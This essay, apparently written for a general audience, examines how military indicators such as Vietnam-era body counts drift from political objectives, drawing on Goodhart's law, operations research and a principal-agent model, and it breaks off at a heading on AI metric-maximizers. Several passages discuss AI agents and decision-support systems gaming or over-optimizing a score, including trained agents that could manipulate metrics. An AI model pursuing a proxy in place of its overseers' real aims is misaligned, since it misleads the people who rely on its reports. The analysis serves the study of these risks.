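# Designs for keeping automated military metrics tied to political objectives

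## How a military indicator comes apart from the purpose of a war

Armed forces use numbers to judge how a war is going. Staffs count targets struck, enemy soldiers killed, aircraft ready to fly and villages under a friendly government's control. Commanders use the totals to decide what to do next and to tell political leaders whether the effort is working. The American military calls this work operations assessment, and software does a growing share of it. AI systems now compute many of the numbers, rank targets and plans by them, and sometimes act on them. An old danger is that people or machines that pursue a number for its own sake can raise it while the government fails to achieve its aims in the war. Defence and AI analysts have proposed several safeguards against this.

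A government's political objective is the condition it uses force to bring about. For much of the Vietnam War, the American objective was a non-communist South Vietnam that could stand on its own without American troops. This kind of condition can't be measured directly, so staffs rely on indicators (also called metrics), which are numbers or ratings they use to judge how an operation is going. An indicator that stands in for such an objective is called a proxy.

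Military analysts distinguish measures of performance, which record what a force did, such as strikes flown or leaflets dropped, from measures of effectiveness, which record whether those actions changed the situation as the force intended. Gregory Daddis's *No Sure Victory* (2009), a history of how the US Army judged its progress in Vietnam, quotes an example from an American major who had served there. The major told a symposium in 1966 that it is a sign of success if a villager warns soldiers about mines along the road, and a sign of failure if the villager keeps quiet.

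Optimization pressure is how hard a person, unit or AI system searches for actions that raise an indicator. A general creates little of this pressure by reading a number once a month, but a great deal if he also uses it to decide which colonels to promote.

### The body count in Vietnam

In Normandy in 1944, American commanders could follow their progress on a map. Vietnam had no front line, and the enemy often returned to cleared ground after American troops left. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk set goals for General William Westmoreland, the head of the US Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV). These included raising the share of the population living in secure areas and killing enemy soldiers as fast as the enemy could field new ones. Westmoreland planned to destroy the enemy's large units first and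 then turn to "pacification", the work of securing and winning over the villages. He was aiming for a crossover point at which enemy losses would exceed replacements, and he needed a count of enemy dead to judge how close it was.

The body count was soon used to judge units as well as to track attrition. Daddis describes a contest in the 25th Infantry Division, "Best of the Pack", that gave a platoon 10 points for each possible enemy body, 100 for a captured crew-served weapon and 200 for a tactical radio. The platoon lost 500 for each American death. Senior officers used the resulting "index of efficiency" to compare platoons, though it gave no points for making villages safer. Officers served short tours and had few other ways to stand out. When McNamara visited one division in October 1966, he showed his displeasure that its count was lower than another's. Analysts in his Office of Systems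 Analysis saw that padding a claim carried no penalty, whereas a low figure could bring awkward questions about American losses.

The body count influenced commanders even without pressure from above. One brigade commander in the 9th Infantry Division reviewed his tactics and intelligence because his count was low, although his superior had not pressed him to raise it. He concluded that his battalions were doing their job of providing local security and that the enemy was avoiding them.

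Meanwhile, the United States was making little progress in the war. Reported enemy deaths came to 57,000 in the first half of 1966, yet MACV's estimate of enemy strength rose by 52,000 between January and August, to 282,000. Its June report showed a gain of a tenth of one percent in the secure population. The enemy also had much influence over the body count. One Army report found that enemy forces had started 88 percent of the fighting, and the Systems Analysis office concluded that they lost large numbers of men only when they chose to stand and fight.

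Contemporaries disagreed about how much units inflated their counts of enemy dead. The Systems Analysis office estimated enemy deaths at 29 percent below MACV's count for 1966 and 34 percent below it for 1967, while several other studies judged the counts, if anything, too low. In *Are We Winning?*, a short history of operations assessment, Mushen and Schroden (2014) argue that the main problem was not accuracy, because even an exact count would have been the wrong measure for fighting an insurgency when it came from a failing strategy of attrition.

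Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 through May 1969, was an extreme case of judging progress by body count. Major General Julian Ewell's 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy killed for 242 American dead. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. The US command, MACV, attributed the gap to night fighting, kills from the air and the ease of dropping a rifle into a canal. Reporters asked how many of the dead were unarmed civilians. John Paul Vann, the senior American pacification adviser in the region, thought the division was doing pacification more harm than good. By the end of 1969, Ewell had been promoted to lieutenant general and given a larger command, while the government held fewer than half of the hamlets in two Delta provinces.

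A better number would not have been enough, in Daddis's account, because few officers knew how to judge progress against an insurgency and MACV never agreed on a strategy for the numbers to measure. As a result, he writes, it "went about measuring everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing". He wrote his dissertation, published as a book of the same title in 2011, partly to correct the belief that the Army counted bodies and little else. MACV also tracked force ratios, weapons losses, road security, hamlet defences and rounds of naval gunfire. Events in 1969 support his account. In August of that year MACV received a new mission that no longer included defeating the enemy, but it did not change its progress briefings.

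Mushen and Schroden give the body count more weight than Daddis does, treating it as the primary measure of progress from 1966 to 1968. The difference is smaller than it looks because Daddis also calls it a dominant indicator for 1966, and all three writers put much of the blame on the strategy behind the number. If they are right, replacing a bad indicator with a better one will not be enough when nobody has decided what the indicator is for.

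### Goodhart's law and its four routes

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin reworded the idea in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). People now usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

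That describes what happens but not why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. They often occur together, but the distinction is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

The simplest of the four failures is selection on noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional. Every proxy contains some error. Picking the options with the highest scores therefore means picking partly for merit and partly for lucky error, so the chosen options turn out worse than their scores. If half of the variation in a rating of district security is error, the best estimate for a district rated ten points above average is that it is only five points above. This failure is also the mildest, since an analyst who knows how noisy a rating is can adjust for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents,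 treats it as the easiest to overcome.

An indicator may also fail at extreme values, even if it tracked the objective well over the range that people had observed. In earlier wars, killing enemy soldiers usually did advance larger aims, and Daddis allows that the body count probably suited brigades fighting North Vietnamese regulars. But Ewell's division pushed the count to record levels in populated country, where a higher count meant more firepower, which turned villagers against the Americans. Such failures are hard to foresee because an indicator can stop tracking the objective abruptly.

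An indicator and a goal can also move together without either causing the other, so forcing the indicator up may leave the goal no closer. A teacher who alters her pupils' marks raises the marks without teaching the pupils anything. In 1944, enemy deaths and victory went together because both followed from beating the German army in the field. In Vietnam, a barrage on a suspected position could raise the body count without any of the gains that used to accompany enemy deaths. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen even to someone who has understood the past data perfectly, because the intervention itself changes the relationship.

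The last mechanism is deliberate gaming, or adversarial Goodhart, in which someone with other aims exploits the number. The usual example, which may be legend, is a British bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Padded body counts are another example. An enemy who decides when to fight also fits in a way, because that decision affects how many bodies there are to count. War is a harder setting than a school or a central bank because an opponent can distort an indicator even when no reward is tied to it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) extends the scheme to several interacting agents, who can cause these failures by accident or exploit them in more complicated ways than one agent can.

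Continuing to pursue an indicator that no longer tracks the purpose of a war may merely waste effort, or it may do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the indicator is wrong by a very large amount.

### What automation changes

MACV had several computers, but a military indicator can diverge from the purpose of a war without them. Manheim and Garrabrant expect AI to make the problem more serious because Goodhart effects grow with the power used to optimize the proxy.

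MACV's evaluation reports came out monthly, but software can recompute an indicator whenever a new sensor report arrives. The updated number can influence that night's strikes, and an officer who doubts it has less time to say so.

Automation also widens the search. A planning staff might compare three courses of action, while a program can score thousands. Suppose the options' merits and the errors in their scores follow bell curves of equal width. The top score among three options will then overstate that option's merit by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, and the top score among a thousand by about 2.3. The top scorer among a thousand is still the better option on average, so random error alone does not make a wide search harmful. A wide search is risky because it also turns up strange options, including some far outside past experience and some that raise the number in ways no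 planner thought to forbid.

Software that ranks options by a score also lacks a soldier's unstated sense of what the score is for. In late 1965, as the siege of a Special Forces camp at Pleiku was lifting, MACV's chief of staff demanded a body count for a briefing. Major Charles Beckwith, who commanded the camp, refused to give any figure until he could get outside the wire and count. His refusal did not stop Saigon from announcing one. By the time he reported forty enemy casualties, Saigon had already announced a figure five times as large. Still, some officers did resist such demands, whereas a ranking program will keep ranking options unless its designers have built in conditions for stopping.

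How much all this matters depends on the job that the AI has. AI that counts turns imagery, intercepts and reports into figures such as vehicles destroyed. People still decide what to do with the figures, and the lessons of Vietnam carry over almost directly, with misclassification taking the place of padding. (A Marine lieutenant remembered the rule of thumb that anyone dead and Vietnamese was Vietcong. A badly trained classifier could apply the same rule much faster.)

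A decision-support system is AI that combines data and recommends targets, priorities or plans for people to approve. The score it gives each option determines which ones a commander sees. This puts optimization pressure on the indicator even if no officer's career depends on it, and the commander's approval can't recover an option that was ranked too low to be shown.

AI agents choose and carry out steps themselves, and their developers may have trained them by rewarding a higher score, so both the agents and the people around them can game a metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of language models optimized too hard against a learned score, set aside deliberate manipulation by the models because those of the time were too weak for it. It cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger models, and designers of current systems should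 not count on that weakness. The historical record helps least with agents, and claims about forces run largely by AI are extrapolations from human armies, decision-support tools and laboratory experiments.

### The CNA list of remedies

The fullest list of remedies written for a military audience is in *Goodhart's Law* (September 2022), by Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), an American defence research organisation. The paper argues that measures of effectiveness are hard to manipulate but also hard to obtain, and that sometimes nobody can define them. Analysts therefore settle for measures of performance, which are easy to collect but also easy to manipulate. Besides the body count, the paper cites the readiness rates of modern fighter aircraft and the habit of spending a budget in full to avoid losing it.

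They make fourteen recommendations, nine to analysts and five to the organisations that employ them. Two, training analysts in Goodhart's law and sharing good practice, support every safeguard. The other twelve roughly match the steps of building a protected system of indicators, as follows.

| Step | Recommendations by Stumborg and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Objectives set by civilians | Answer the questions that need answers, not the ones for which data happen to exist; help customers fix authoritative definitions that are hard to manipulate |
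| Indicators kept apart from incentives | Collect data secretly, or after the activity is over |
| Several indicators | Prefer measures of effectiveness; measure all relevant characteristics, not a representative few |
| Rotation | Randomize the measures over time |
| Limits on optimization | None |
| Independent assessment | Use data from outside the organisation under measurement; generate new data by scientific method; avoid manipulated data; return to direct measurement in the field |
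| Red-team review | Wargame or red-team proposed measures; build Goodhart's law into peer review and finished products |

The empty row is understandable because the list was written for human organisations, where fatigue and limited staff time already restrict how hard anyone can pursue a number. Software doesn't have these limits, so ideas for this step have to come from AI research. The list is also meant for people who measure, and mostly omits the duties of political leaders. Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies add work for managers who already face tight schedules, and that managers may be tempted to dismiss the harm from skipping them because it comes later.

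Two of the recommendations look weaker in light of the Vietnam record. Measures of effectiveness may be harder to manipulate, but it is still possible. The Hamlet Evaluation System, which MACV used to judge pacification, tried to measure effects by scoring between 11,000 and 13,000 hamlets every month on six factors and combining the results into a single national figure. Daddis reports that a senior officer of the 25th Infantry Division tried to redraw the boundaries of three contested hamlets to create one fairly secure hamlet, but the local American adviser refused to go along.

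A bigger problem with the advice to measure all relevant characteristics is that relevance depends on what the government is trying to achieve, and MACV's officers never agreed on what that was. MACV's staff came close to following the advice and were overwhelmed by data that few people analysed.

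## Writing the objective that civilians set

MACV's officers never agreed on what their numbers were for, and they could not have resolved that by choosing different indicators. The first safeguard is therefore a terminal objective, a written statement by civilian authorities of the condition at which an operation has succeeded and should end. Anyone who builds or reads an indicator can check it against that statement.

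A hypothetical operation shows what the statement has to contain. A militia fires rockets across a border, and 40,000 residents have fled the district where they land. The government orders its forces to stop the fire so that these people can go home and stay there. Its forces use a decision-support system to find rocket launchers and rank them for attack. The number of launchers destroyed could climb all year while families stay away, since the militia might replace its launchers or build cheap decoys. That number is still a tempting proxy for the government's objective, because drones can film every hit, a new total is ready each morning, and a militia with fewer launchers ought to fire fewer rockets.

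| Part of the terminal objective | Wording in the invented operation |
|---|---|
| Condition sought | At least 36,000 of the 40,000 displaced residents live at home and have done so for six months |
| Who certifies it | The interior minister, after hearing the district's elected council |
| Limits that nobody may trade away | No occupation of land across the border; no strike above the cabinet's ceiling on expected civilian deaths; no forcing or paying residents to return |
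| Evidence of failure | Launchers destroyed rises for three months while the number of residents at home does not, or families who returned leave again |
| Lapse date | 180 days after signature, unless the cabinet votes to renew |

The condition describes residents' lives, not the force's actions. Writing it takes some back and forth, because officials often name a means when asked for an end. An official who asks where to put a new medical centre may want a healthier district, so a good analyst drafts that broader aim and asks whether it is what the official meant. The cabinet also has to set the threshold of 36,000, because some families will have settled elsewhere for good and how many returns are enough is a political judgement.

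The interior minister certifies success because the commander and the defence ministry have too great a stake in the answer. The ban on forcing or paying people to return keeps officials from meeting the condition only on paper by bussing families back under fire.

Software can enforce a limit on expected civilian deaths by excluding every option that exceeds it, but not by merely subtracting points for deaths. Suppose the ranking program adds ten points for each launcher and subtracts one for each expected civilian death. One launcher then outweighs nine deaths, and a large enough cluster of launchers outweighs any number. A larger penalty raises the number of launchers needed to outweigh a given number of deaths, but enough launchers still can. If the program instead removes every option above the ceiling before it ranks the rest, no number of launchers can make up for exceeding it. The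 limit is still only as reliable as the program's estimate of expected deaths.

Before the operation starts, officials need to write down what would count as evidence of failure, because afterwards they can explain away almost any result. MACV had an explanation for the missing weapons after Speedy Express, and a staff counting launchers would have one for the empty houses.

A lapse date shifts the burden of argument from the operation's critics to its supporters, who have to make the case for continuing it. Germany's parliament, for example, approves deployments abroad for fixed periods, usually a year at most, and has to vote again to extend them. By contrast, the US Congress put no end date in its 2001 authorization of force against those behind the September 11 attacks, and presidents were still relying on it twenty years later. An enemy who learns the date may try to wait it out, and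 renewal can become a formality. Even so, the date gives a ranking program a stopping condition it would otherwise lack, provided that the program's permission to nominate targets expires on the same day.

### From end state to indicator

American and NATO planners already have a chain that is supposed to connect political purposes to daily numbers. They begin with an end state, the conditions they want to exist when the operation is over. From it they derive objectives, the goals that would bring those conditions about. They then identify effects, the changes in an opponent's or a population's behaviour or situation that would achieve each objective. Finally, they give units tasks meant to produce the effects and choose indicators to show whether the effects have appeared.

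In the invented operation, the end state is a district where people live safely at home. The objective is for the militia to stop firing into the district, the effect is that its crews can't or won't launch, and the task is to strike launchers. The number of rockets landing per week would be a measure of effectiveness, and the number of launchers destroyed would be a measure of performance.

Every link in this chain is a guess about cause and effect. *Military Assessment Overview*, a chapter of an online course for assessment analysts, quotes American joint doctrine from 2022 on how a commander should test these guesses. The commander first asks whether the overall approach is still valid and only then looks at the activities that support it. If the approach has failed, there is "no reason to examine any of the supporting activities". A staff that opens its morning briefing with the number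 of launchers destroyed reverses this order by reporting on an activity first.

Efforts to tie metrics to political objectives usually fail at the last step, when someone has to pick the indicators. Colonel Jeremy Mushtare, an information-operations adviser in the US Army, argues in *MOE as a Chimera* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that doctrine gives staffs a process for assessment but no method. An annex to the main joint planning manual lists six steps, from developing an approach to adapting the plan, but leaves the choice of indicators largely to professional judgement. Most theatre armies and corps have no posts for assessment specialists, so the work often goes to officers with other jobs or to a headquarters' single operations research analyst.

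In 2022, Mushtare's team had to assess a large exercise with a partner country in the Indo-Pacific. The command relied on tools that scraped social media and online news. Halfway through, a crisis over Taiwan filled the news, and the staff concluded that the exercise had had "limited impact" because few people were discussing it online. But intelligence and diplomatic reports suggested that the exercise was shaping the partner's views and complicating an adversary's plans. Nobody had decided beforehand what evidence would matter, so the staff used the data that were easiest to get. This is one officer's account of one exercise, but Stumborg and colleagues warn about the same habit.

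He also points out that armies treat battle damage assessment, the work of judging what a strike destroyed, as a specialist task with dedicated collection and validated methods, but judge political and social effects mostly by opinion. This imbalance matters more as software takes over the counting, because an AI system trained on the available records would learn a great deal about launchers and very little about why families stay away.

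Listing one effect per task causes a different problem, because a single action affects several groups at once. For activities in a foreign country, the Small Wars Journal article lists the adversary's leaders, the host country's leaders, its population, foreign intelligence services and partner forces. A night of strikes on launchers might deter the militia and also convince the displaced residents that the war is getting worse, but the chain would have no place to record the second result.

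Developers could test whether a decision-support system follows the chain upward as well as down. In CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan propose that defence organisations test AI models much as they would judge junior staff officers, by how well the models interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. They would also test whether a model can adapt to a changing political context. For the invented operation, testers could give the system reports that launcher losses no longer affect the rate of fire, and see whether it flags a problem with the task or goes on ranking launchers.

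### Suboptimization and the guns on merchant ships

Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation who later became McNamara's comptroller at the Pentagon, studied the general form of this problem. Nobody can analyse a whole war at once, so analysts look for the best solution to one part of it, which Hitch called suboptimization. This does no harm if the criterion for the part agrees with the aims of the whole, but otherwise a better solution to the part can leave the whole worse off.

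In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that analysts had neglected the choice of criterion. They seemed to adopt the first plausible payoff they thought of, or to try several and let a commander compromise among the results. Hitch argued that careful calculation with the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question, and that without good ways to choose criteria, quantitative methods "may prove worse than useless" to governments. In a later comment, *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, he agreed with a colleague that the most common fallacies in operations research arise in choosing criteria.

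A case from the Second World War shows how much can depend on the criterion. Enemy aircraft were damaging many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, so the British put anti-aircraft guns and crews on some of them. Guns were scarce and the crews had little training. As Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* retells it, the gunners shot down the attacking plane in only 4 percent of attacks. By that measure, the guns would have been better used elsewhere, and the argument about them lasted nearly a year.

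Analysts then reconsidered the guns' purpose, which was to protect the ship. A gun could do that by spoiling a bomber's aim, even if it never hit the bomber. The analysts compared ships that had fired during low-level attacks with ships that had not. Bombs were less accurate against the ships that fired, and those ships were less than half as likely to sink. Dive-bombing attacks showed the same pattern, and the guns stayed on the ships. The comparison was not an experiment, and crews that fired may also have had more warning or better training. Still, it measured the outcome that mattered, the ships' survival, which even a perfect count of downed aircraft would not have done.

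The same criterion could also count against a device. The Allies fitted about 600 merchant ships with nets that could stop about 85 percent of one type of German torpedo and 20 percent of another. Allowing for the mix of torpedoes and the part of the hull left uncovered, analysts put the protection at 44 percent. But of 25 torpedoed ships that carried nets, only ten were known to have had them in use. The nets saved some ships, but fitting them cost about twice as much as those ships and their cargoes were worth. To conclude that the nets were not worth the money, analysts had to look one level above the number of ships saved and ask what else the money could have bought.

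Every objective is also a means to a higher one. Saving ships is a means of supplying armies, which is a means of winning the war. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, said there is no essential difference between means and ends in such a hierarchy, and that an analyst often can't help with low-level choices without also working on the higher ones. This is a reason to show the terminal objective to the engineers who design the launcher rankings as well as the generals.

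Hitch also warned against "false hopes for authoritarian or external solutions" to the choice of objectives, so he would probably not have expected a minister's signature to settle it. Decades later, Watts reviewed historical attempts in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* and concluded that no general method for choosing criteria is known.

### Ukraine's aim of 50,000 losses a month

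Civilians can choose a proxy as easily as soldiers can. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's new defence minister, announced a strategic goal of killing 50,000 Russian soldiers a month, up from 35,000 the month before, Interfax-Ukraine reported. President Volodymyr Zelensky called a figure of about 50,000 the "optimal level" of Russian losses, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*. Voters had elected Zelensky and parliament had appointed Fedorov, so the goal would meet any requirement that civilians set the objective. But monthly losses are only a proxy for progress towards Ukraine's political objective, which Powers (2026), in *Russia suffers record troop losses in October*, conveys by quoting the General Staff's promise to keep inflicting losses until "the complete cessation of Russia's armed aggression".

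The leaders' reasoning, as Zelensky described it, is that losses at this level would exceed the reinforcements Russia could send. Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia aims to recruit over 400,000 soldiers in 2026* (2025) that Russia planned to recruit 409,000 soldiers in 2026. That is about 34,000 a month, so permanent losses of 50,000 a month would shrink the Russian army by about 16,000 a month.

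This is the same idea as Westmoreland's crossover point, but Ukraine has better grounds for using it. The war has a front line, the enemy wears uniforms and has done much of the attacking, and drones film many of the hits.

Whether 50,000 is enough depends on which casualties are counted. Fedorov spoke of killing, but by April he was reporting soldiers "killed or seriously wounded", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). The scheme it covers also ties units' equipment to such hits. The General Staff's monthly totals include wounded soldiers regardless of severity, some of whom return to the front. In President of Ukraine's *Preparation for a New Wave of Mobilization in Russia* (2026), Ukraine's intelligence services put Russian losses from January through July at about 240,000, at least 140,000 of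 them irrecoverable, compared with 232,000 contract recruits.

If that share holds, 50,000 total losses would remove about 29,000 soldiers for good, while recruitment brought in about 33,000. Permanent losses would match recruitment at about 57,000 total losses. If nearly all of the 50,000 are dead or badly wounded, permanent losses would exceed recruitment well before that point. The true share may also be higher than the intelligence services' minimum. *Russia lost over 50,000 soldiers in September, Bloomberg reports* (Basmat, 2026) cites a NATO official's estimate of more than 50,000 losses for that month, including more than 28,000 killed.

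The enemy can also move the crossover point. The same Ukrainian intelligence briefing described Russian plans to mobilise 300,000 more people in 2026 and another 300,000 in 2027. If 300,000 arrived over a year, Russia would have 25,000 more replacements a month. Forcing Moscow to do this might still help Ukraine, since mobilisation is unpopular. The briefing reported that one Russian region had met only 57 to 69 percent of its monthly recruitment targets. If the theory is that losses will wear down Russia's political will, recruitment figures like these are more relevant than the losses themselves.

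Analysts who accepted that the losses hurt Russia still doubted that they would decide the war. In spring 2026 Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told The Washington Post that Russia could not build reserves at that rate of loss and might struggle to keep up the pace of its operations. But he thought "just killing Russian infantry" would not be enough to win, and that Ukraine also needed to regain its lead in drones and strike deeper behind the front. Franz-Stefan Gady of the Center for a New American Security thought it reasonable to assume that Russia was losing more men than it recruited, but said that it was "not going to run out of manpower" and that its forces were not shrinking significantly.

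Russian losses have since passed the target, at least if the wounded are included. *Defence Forces of Ukraine inflict record russian casualties in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports 54,400 for the month, and *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a new record the following month. In October Ukraine retook 96.2 square kilometres, 10.4 more than Russia captured. That is an improvement on 2025, when Russia was advancing, but the change is small on a very long front, and the war continues.

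Attrition takes time to work, so two months of losses above the target can't refute the theory, but nobody can say what result would. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Fedorov said in January that Ukraine would find out what became of the enemy once losses reached the target. A terminal objective would have turned this into a test by committing the government, for example, to reconsider the strategy if permanent losses exceeded recruitment for six months and Russia's force in Ukraine had not shrunk.

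An expiry date on the objective would have helped as well. Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July 2026 and removed the country's top general, Oleksandr Syrskyi, about a week later. Eckel reported in *Exit 'The Butcher'* that the two men had clashed openly over strategy. Sources in Osmanqizi (2026), *Why Zelensky Removed Fedorov as Ukraine's Defense Minister*, describe a dispute over technology, procurement and battlefield priorities. In October, Basmat still described heavy Russian losses, the aim Fedorov had announced, as a stated strategic objective of Ukraine. The new leadership may well have had good reasons to keep that aim, and an expiry date would have obliged them to give those reasons.

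### How far civilians should reach into operations

If civilians can pick a poor proxy, one response is to keep them away from such details. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington made the classic argument that civilians should decide the ends of policy and a professional officer corps, left free to run its own affairs, should decide how to fight. He thought this autonomy would keep officers out of politics and make them better at their work. People who share his view often cite Lyndon Johnson, who went over bombing targets in North Vietnam with his advisers at Tuesday lunches.

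Eliot Cohen disagreed in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion. All four constantly questioned their generals, often about details, because details could have political consequences. Cohen called this relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly but the civilian has the final word. He argued that civilian leaders in the Vietnam era failed because they paid attention to targets but did not press the generals hard enough about strategy.

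Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilian control of the military as a problem of delegation. Civilians give the military a job, can't see everything it does, and must choose how closely to monitor it. Officers choose whether to do the job as asked or as they prefer, based partly on how likely they think they are to be punished. Feaver holds that civilians in a democracy have a "right to be wrong", so officers should advise against a bad decision but then carry it out. In his account, closer monitoring is not always better, because it takes time and attention. Indicators let civilians monitor with less of both, which helps explain why McNamara's office liked them and why units learned to produce the numbers it wanted.

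None of the three was writing about software, and automation makes Huntington's line harder to draw. Choosing how much weight a ranking program gives to launchers relative to civilian deaths, or to speed relative to the risk of a wider war, is a decision about ends, even though the weights look like a technical matter for officers and engineers. Cohen's argument applies here because a minister who never asks about the weights has unknowingly delegated policy.

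Ministers could write the terminal objective and its limits, approve any change to the software's ranking criteria, and question any indicator they see. Commanders would choose the strikes. Civilians would still make mistakes, as Johnson's did, and the Ukrainian case suggests that they need the written evidence of failure as much as the generals do.

### Aims that leaders keep vague

A practical objection is that leaders often don't want a clear objective. A coalition may support an operation for several incompatible reasons, and a precise objective could break it up. If an enemy learns that the government will stop once 36,000 people are home, it knows how many it has to frighten away. A leader who publishes a test can also fail it in public, and opposition parties will use that failure.

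A more principled version of the objection is that wars change, so a condition that made sense when it was written may be foolish six months later. *Military Assessment Overview* includes, in its list of propositions from recent scholarship on military planning, that objectives should put purpose and direction ahead of narrowly defined end states.

To keep a precise text from the enemy, a cabinet can sign it in secret, share it with a legislative committee and speak in general terms in public. This gives up some public accountability, and such texts leak. The lapse date gives the government a regular occasion to rewrite the condition openly as circumstances change, instead of letting it drift. Coalitions are harder because partners may not agree on a condition. They may still agree on limits and a date, and if they write down two rival conditions, the staff will at least know that a single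 score can't serve both.

A leader who fears being judged a failure has good reason to keep an objective vague, but that fear is not a good reason for a legislature to accept a vague objective. Lawmakers can refuse to fund an operation that has no written objective, though they have often funded such operations.

Vague objectives also do more harm once software does the ranking. A human staff with unclear orders can argue about what the government meant, put off a decision or send a question back up the chain. A ranking program needs a number before it can produce a list. If the cabinet has not defined success, a staff officer or a contractor's engineer will have to choose something the program can count, and in the invented operation that would almost certainly be launchers destroyed.

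## Separating the indicators that steer from those that inform

A cabinet that has written down its objective still has to decide how to use its indicators. Governments use them to direct people, through rankings and rewards, and to learn how the war is going. Robert Austin's book chapter *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations*, which appears on InformIT, draws this distinction for organisations in general. He calls the first use motivational measurement, which is meant to change what people do, and the second informational measurement, which should leave behaviour alone because figures are most likely to be accurate when people act as if nobody were measuring them. Sometimes one measure can't serve both purposes, and Austin warns that trying to make it do so causes dysfunction.

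Commanders or developers use a steering indicator to rank, reward or direct units or AI systems. A held-out indicator informs political leaders and plays no part in any ranking, reward or training process. The term "held-out" comes from machine learning, where developers test a model on data they excluded from its training.

### Three metrics for one attack

Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, use a small principal-agent model to show how steering and informing differ. The model is a formal version of the delegation problem that Feaver described. The principal is a president with his senior advisers, and the agent is the military force in the field. Blanken and Lepore assume that soldiers always use everything they have, whereas economists usually worry that an agent will be lazy. Leaders therefore only need to worry about where the effort goes,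 and a very small reward, such as a medal or a better posting, is enough to redirect it.

In their example, the enemy is either weak or strong. The force knows which, and chooses between a direct and an indirect attack. Leaders see only a metric's reading, not the enemy's strength or the attack. They will end the war once they are certain the result is worth at least 10 to them.

| Enemy | Attack | Value to leaders | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
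|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the force acts only to get the highest reading. Under metric 1, it attacks a weak enemy directly and a strong enemy indirectly, as leaders would want. But the reading is 1 in both cases, so leaders can't tell a result worth 20 from one worth 5, and they keep fighting a war they may already have won.

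Metric 2 reverses this. The force scores highest by attacking a weak enemy indirectly, for a reading of 1, and a strong enemy directly, for a reading of 2. Leaders who understand the incentive can work out from the reading exactly what happened, but the force makes the worst choice in each case, worth 0 or 2, and the war never ends.

Metric 3 is a compromise. Against a weak enemy, the force attacks directly, the reading is 2, and leaders know they can stop. Against a strong enemy, either attack gives a reading of 1, so the force has no reason to choose the better one. Leaders learn that the enemy is strong but not which attack the force chose.

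Blanken and Lepore have leaders pick a single metric. Suppose leaders instead reward the force on metric 1 and collect metric 2 without attaching rewards or penalties to it. By Blanken and Lepore's numbers, the force would then choose the right attack against both weak and strong enemies. Metric 2 would be 0 against a weak enemy and 1 against a strong one, so leaders could also tell which they faced. If officers learn that their promotions depend on metric 2 after all, they will switch to the wrong attack in both cases. Leaders must also know which metric the force is pursuing, because otherwise a 1 on metric 2 could mean an indirect attack on either enemy.

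### Why leaders overrate their progress

In the full model, an agent is either aligned, and pursues the leaders' real goal whatever the metric is, or a metric-maximizer, and pursues only the metric. Blanken and Lepore prove that leaders who face a metric-maximizer but think it may be aligned will overestimate how close they are to success. The proof assumes that the metric's incentives are imperfect and that, for any given action, better conditions raise both the metric and the real value.

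A force that tries to maximize a metric can reach a given value in worse conditions than a force that pursues its leaders' goals, while achieving less of what they want. A body count of 10,000 is therefore better news from an aligned force than from a metric-maximizing one. Leaders who don't know which kind they have will average the two interpretations, and if their force is maximizing the metric, they will be too optimistic.

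Leaders who think the force may be aligned also choose worse metrics. In the model, better information and better incentives both cost money, and each costs more as the total rises. These leaders expect less benefit from good incentives, so they spend too little on them and too much on information.

Blanken and Lepore treat the Second World War as the aligned case. The US Army drafted most of its men for the duration, so a soldier could go home only when the war was won, and everyone understood how destroying enemy forces helped. Leaders could therefore choose metrics solely for the information they provided. In Vietnam a soldier went home after a year regardless of how the war was going, while career officers wanted good numbers during their tours. Official statistics showed enemy losses passing the crossover point in December 1966. Westmoreland brought an optimistic message to Washington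 in November 1967, and President Johnson's popularity rose by ten points in a month. At the end of January 1968, the enemy attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Westmoreland also commended one brigade for the 128 enemy it claimed to have killed at My Lai, where the dead turned out to be civilians.

The two wars illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Blanken and Lepore already knew the outcomes when they assigned each army its type. Treating an army as one agent also leaves out officers like Beckwith, who refused to invent a count. The paper adds that an agent must understand how its actions serve the goal, as well as want to win. The British staffs who nearly took the guns off merchant ships support this point, since they were as committed to victory as anyone.

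### Whether AI systems are metric-maximizers

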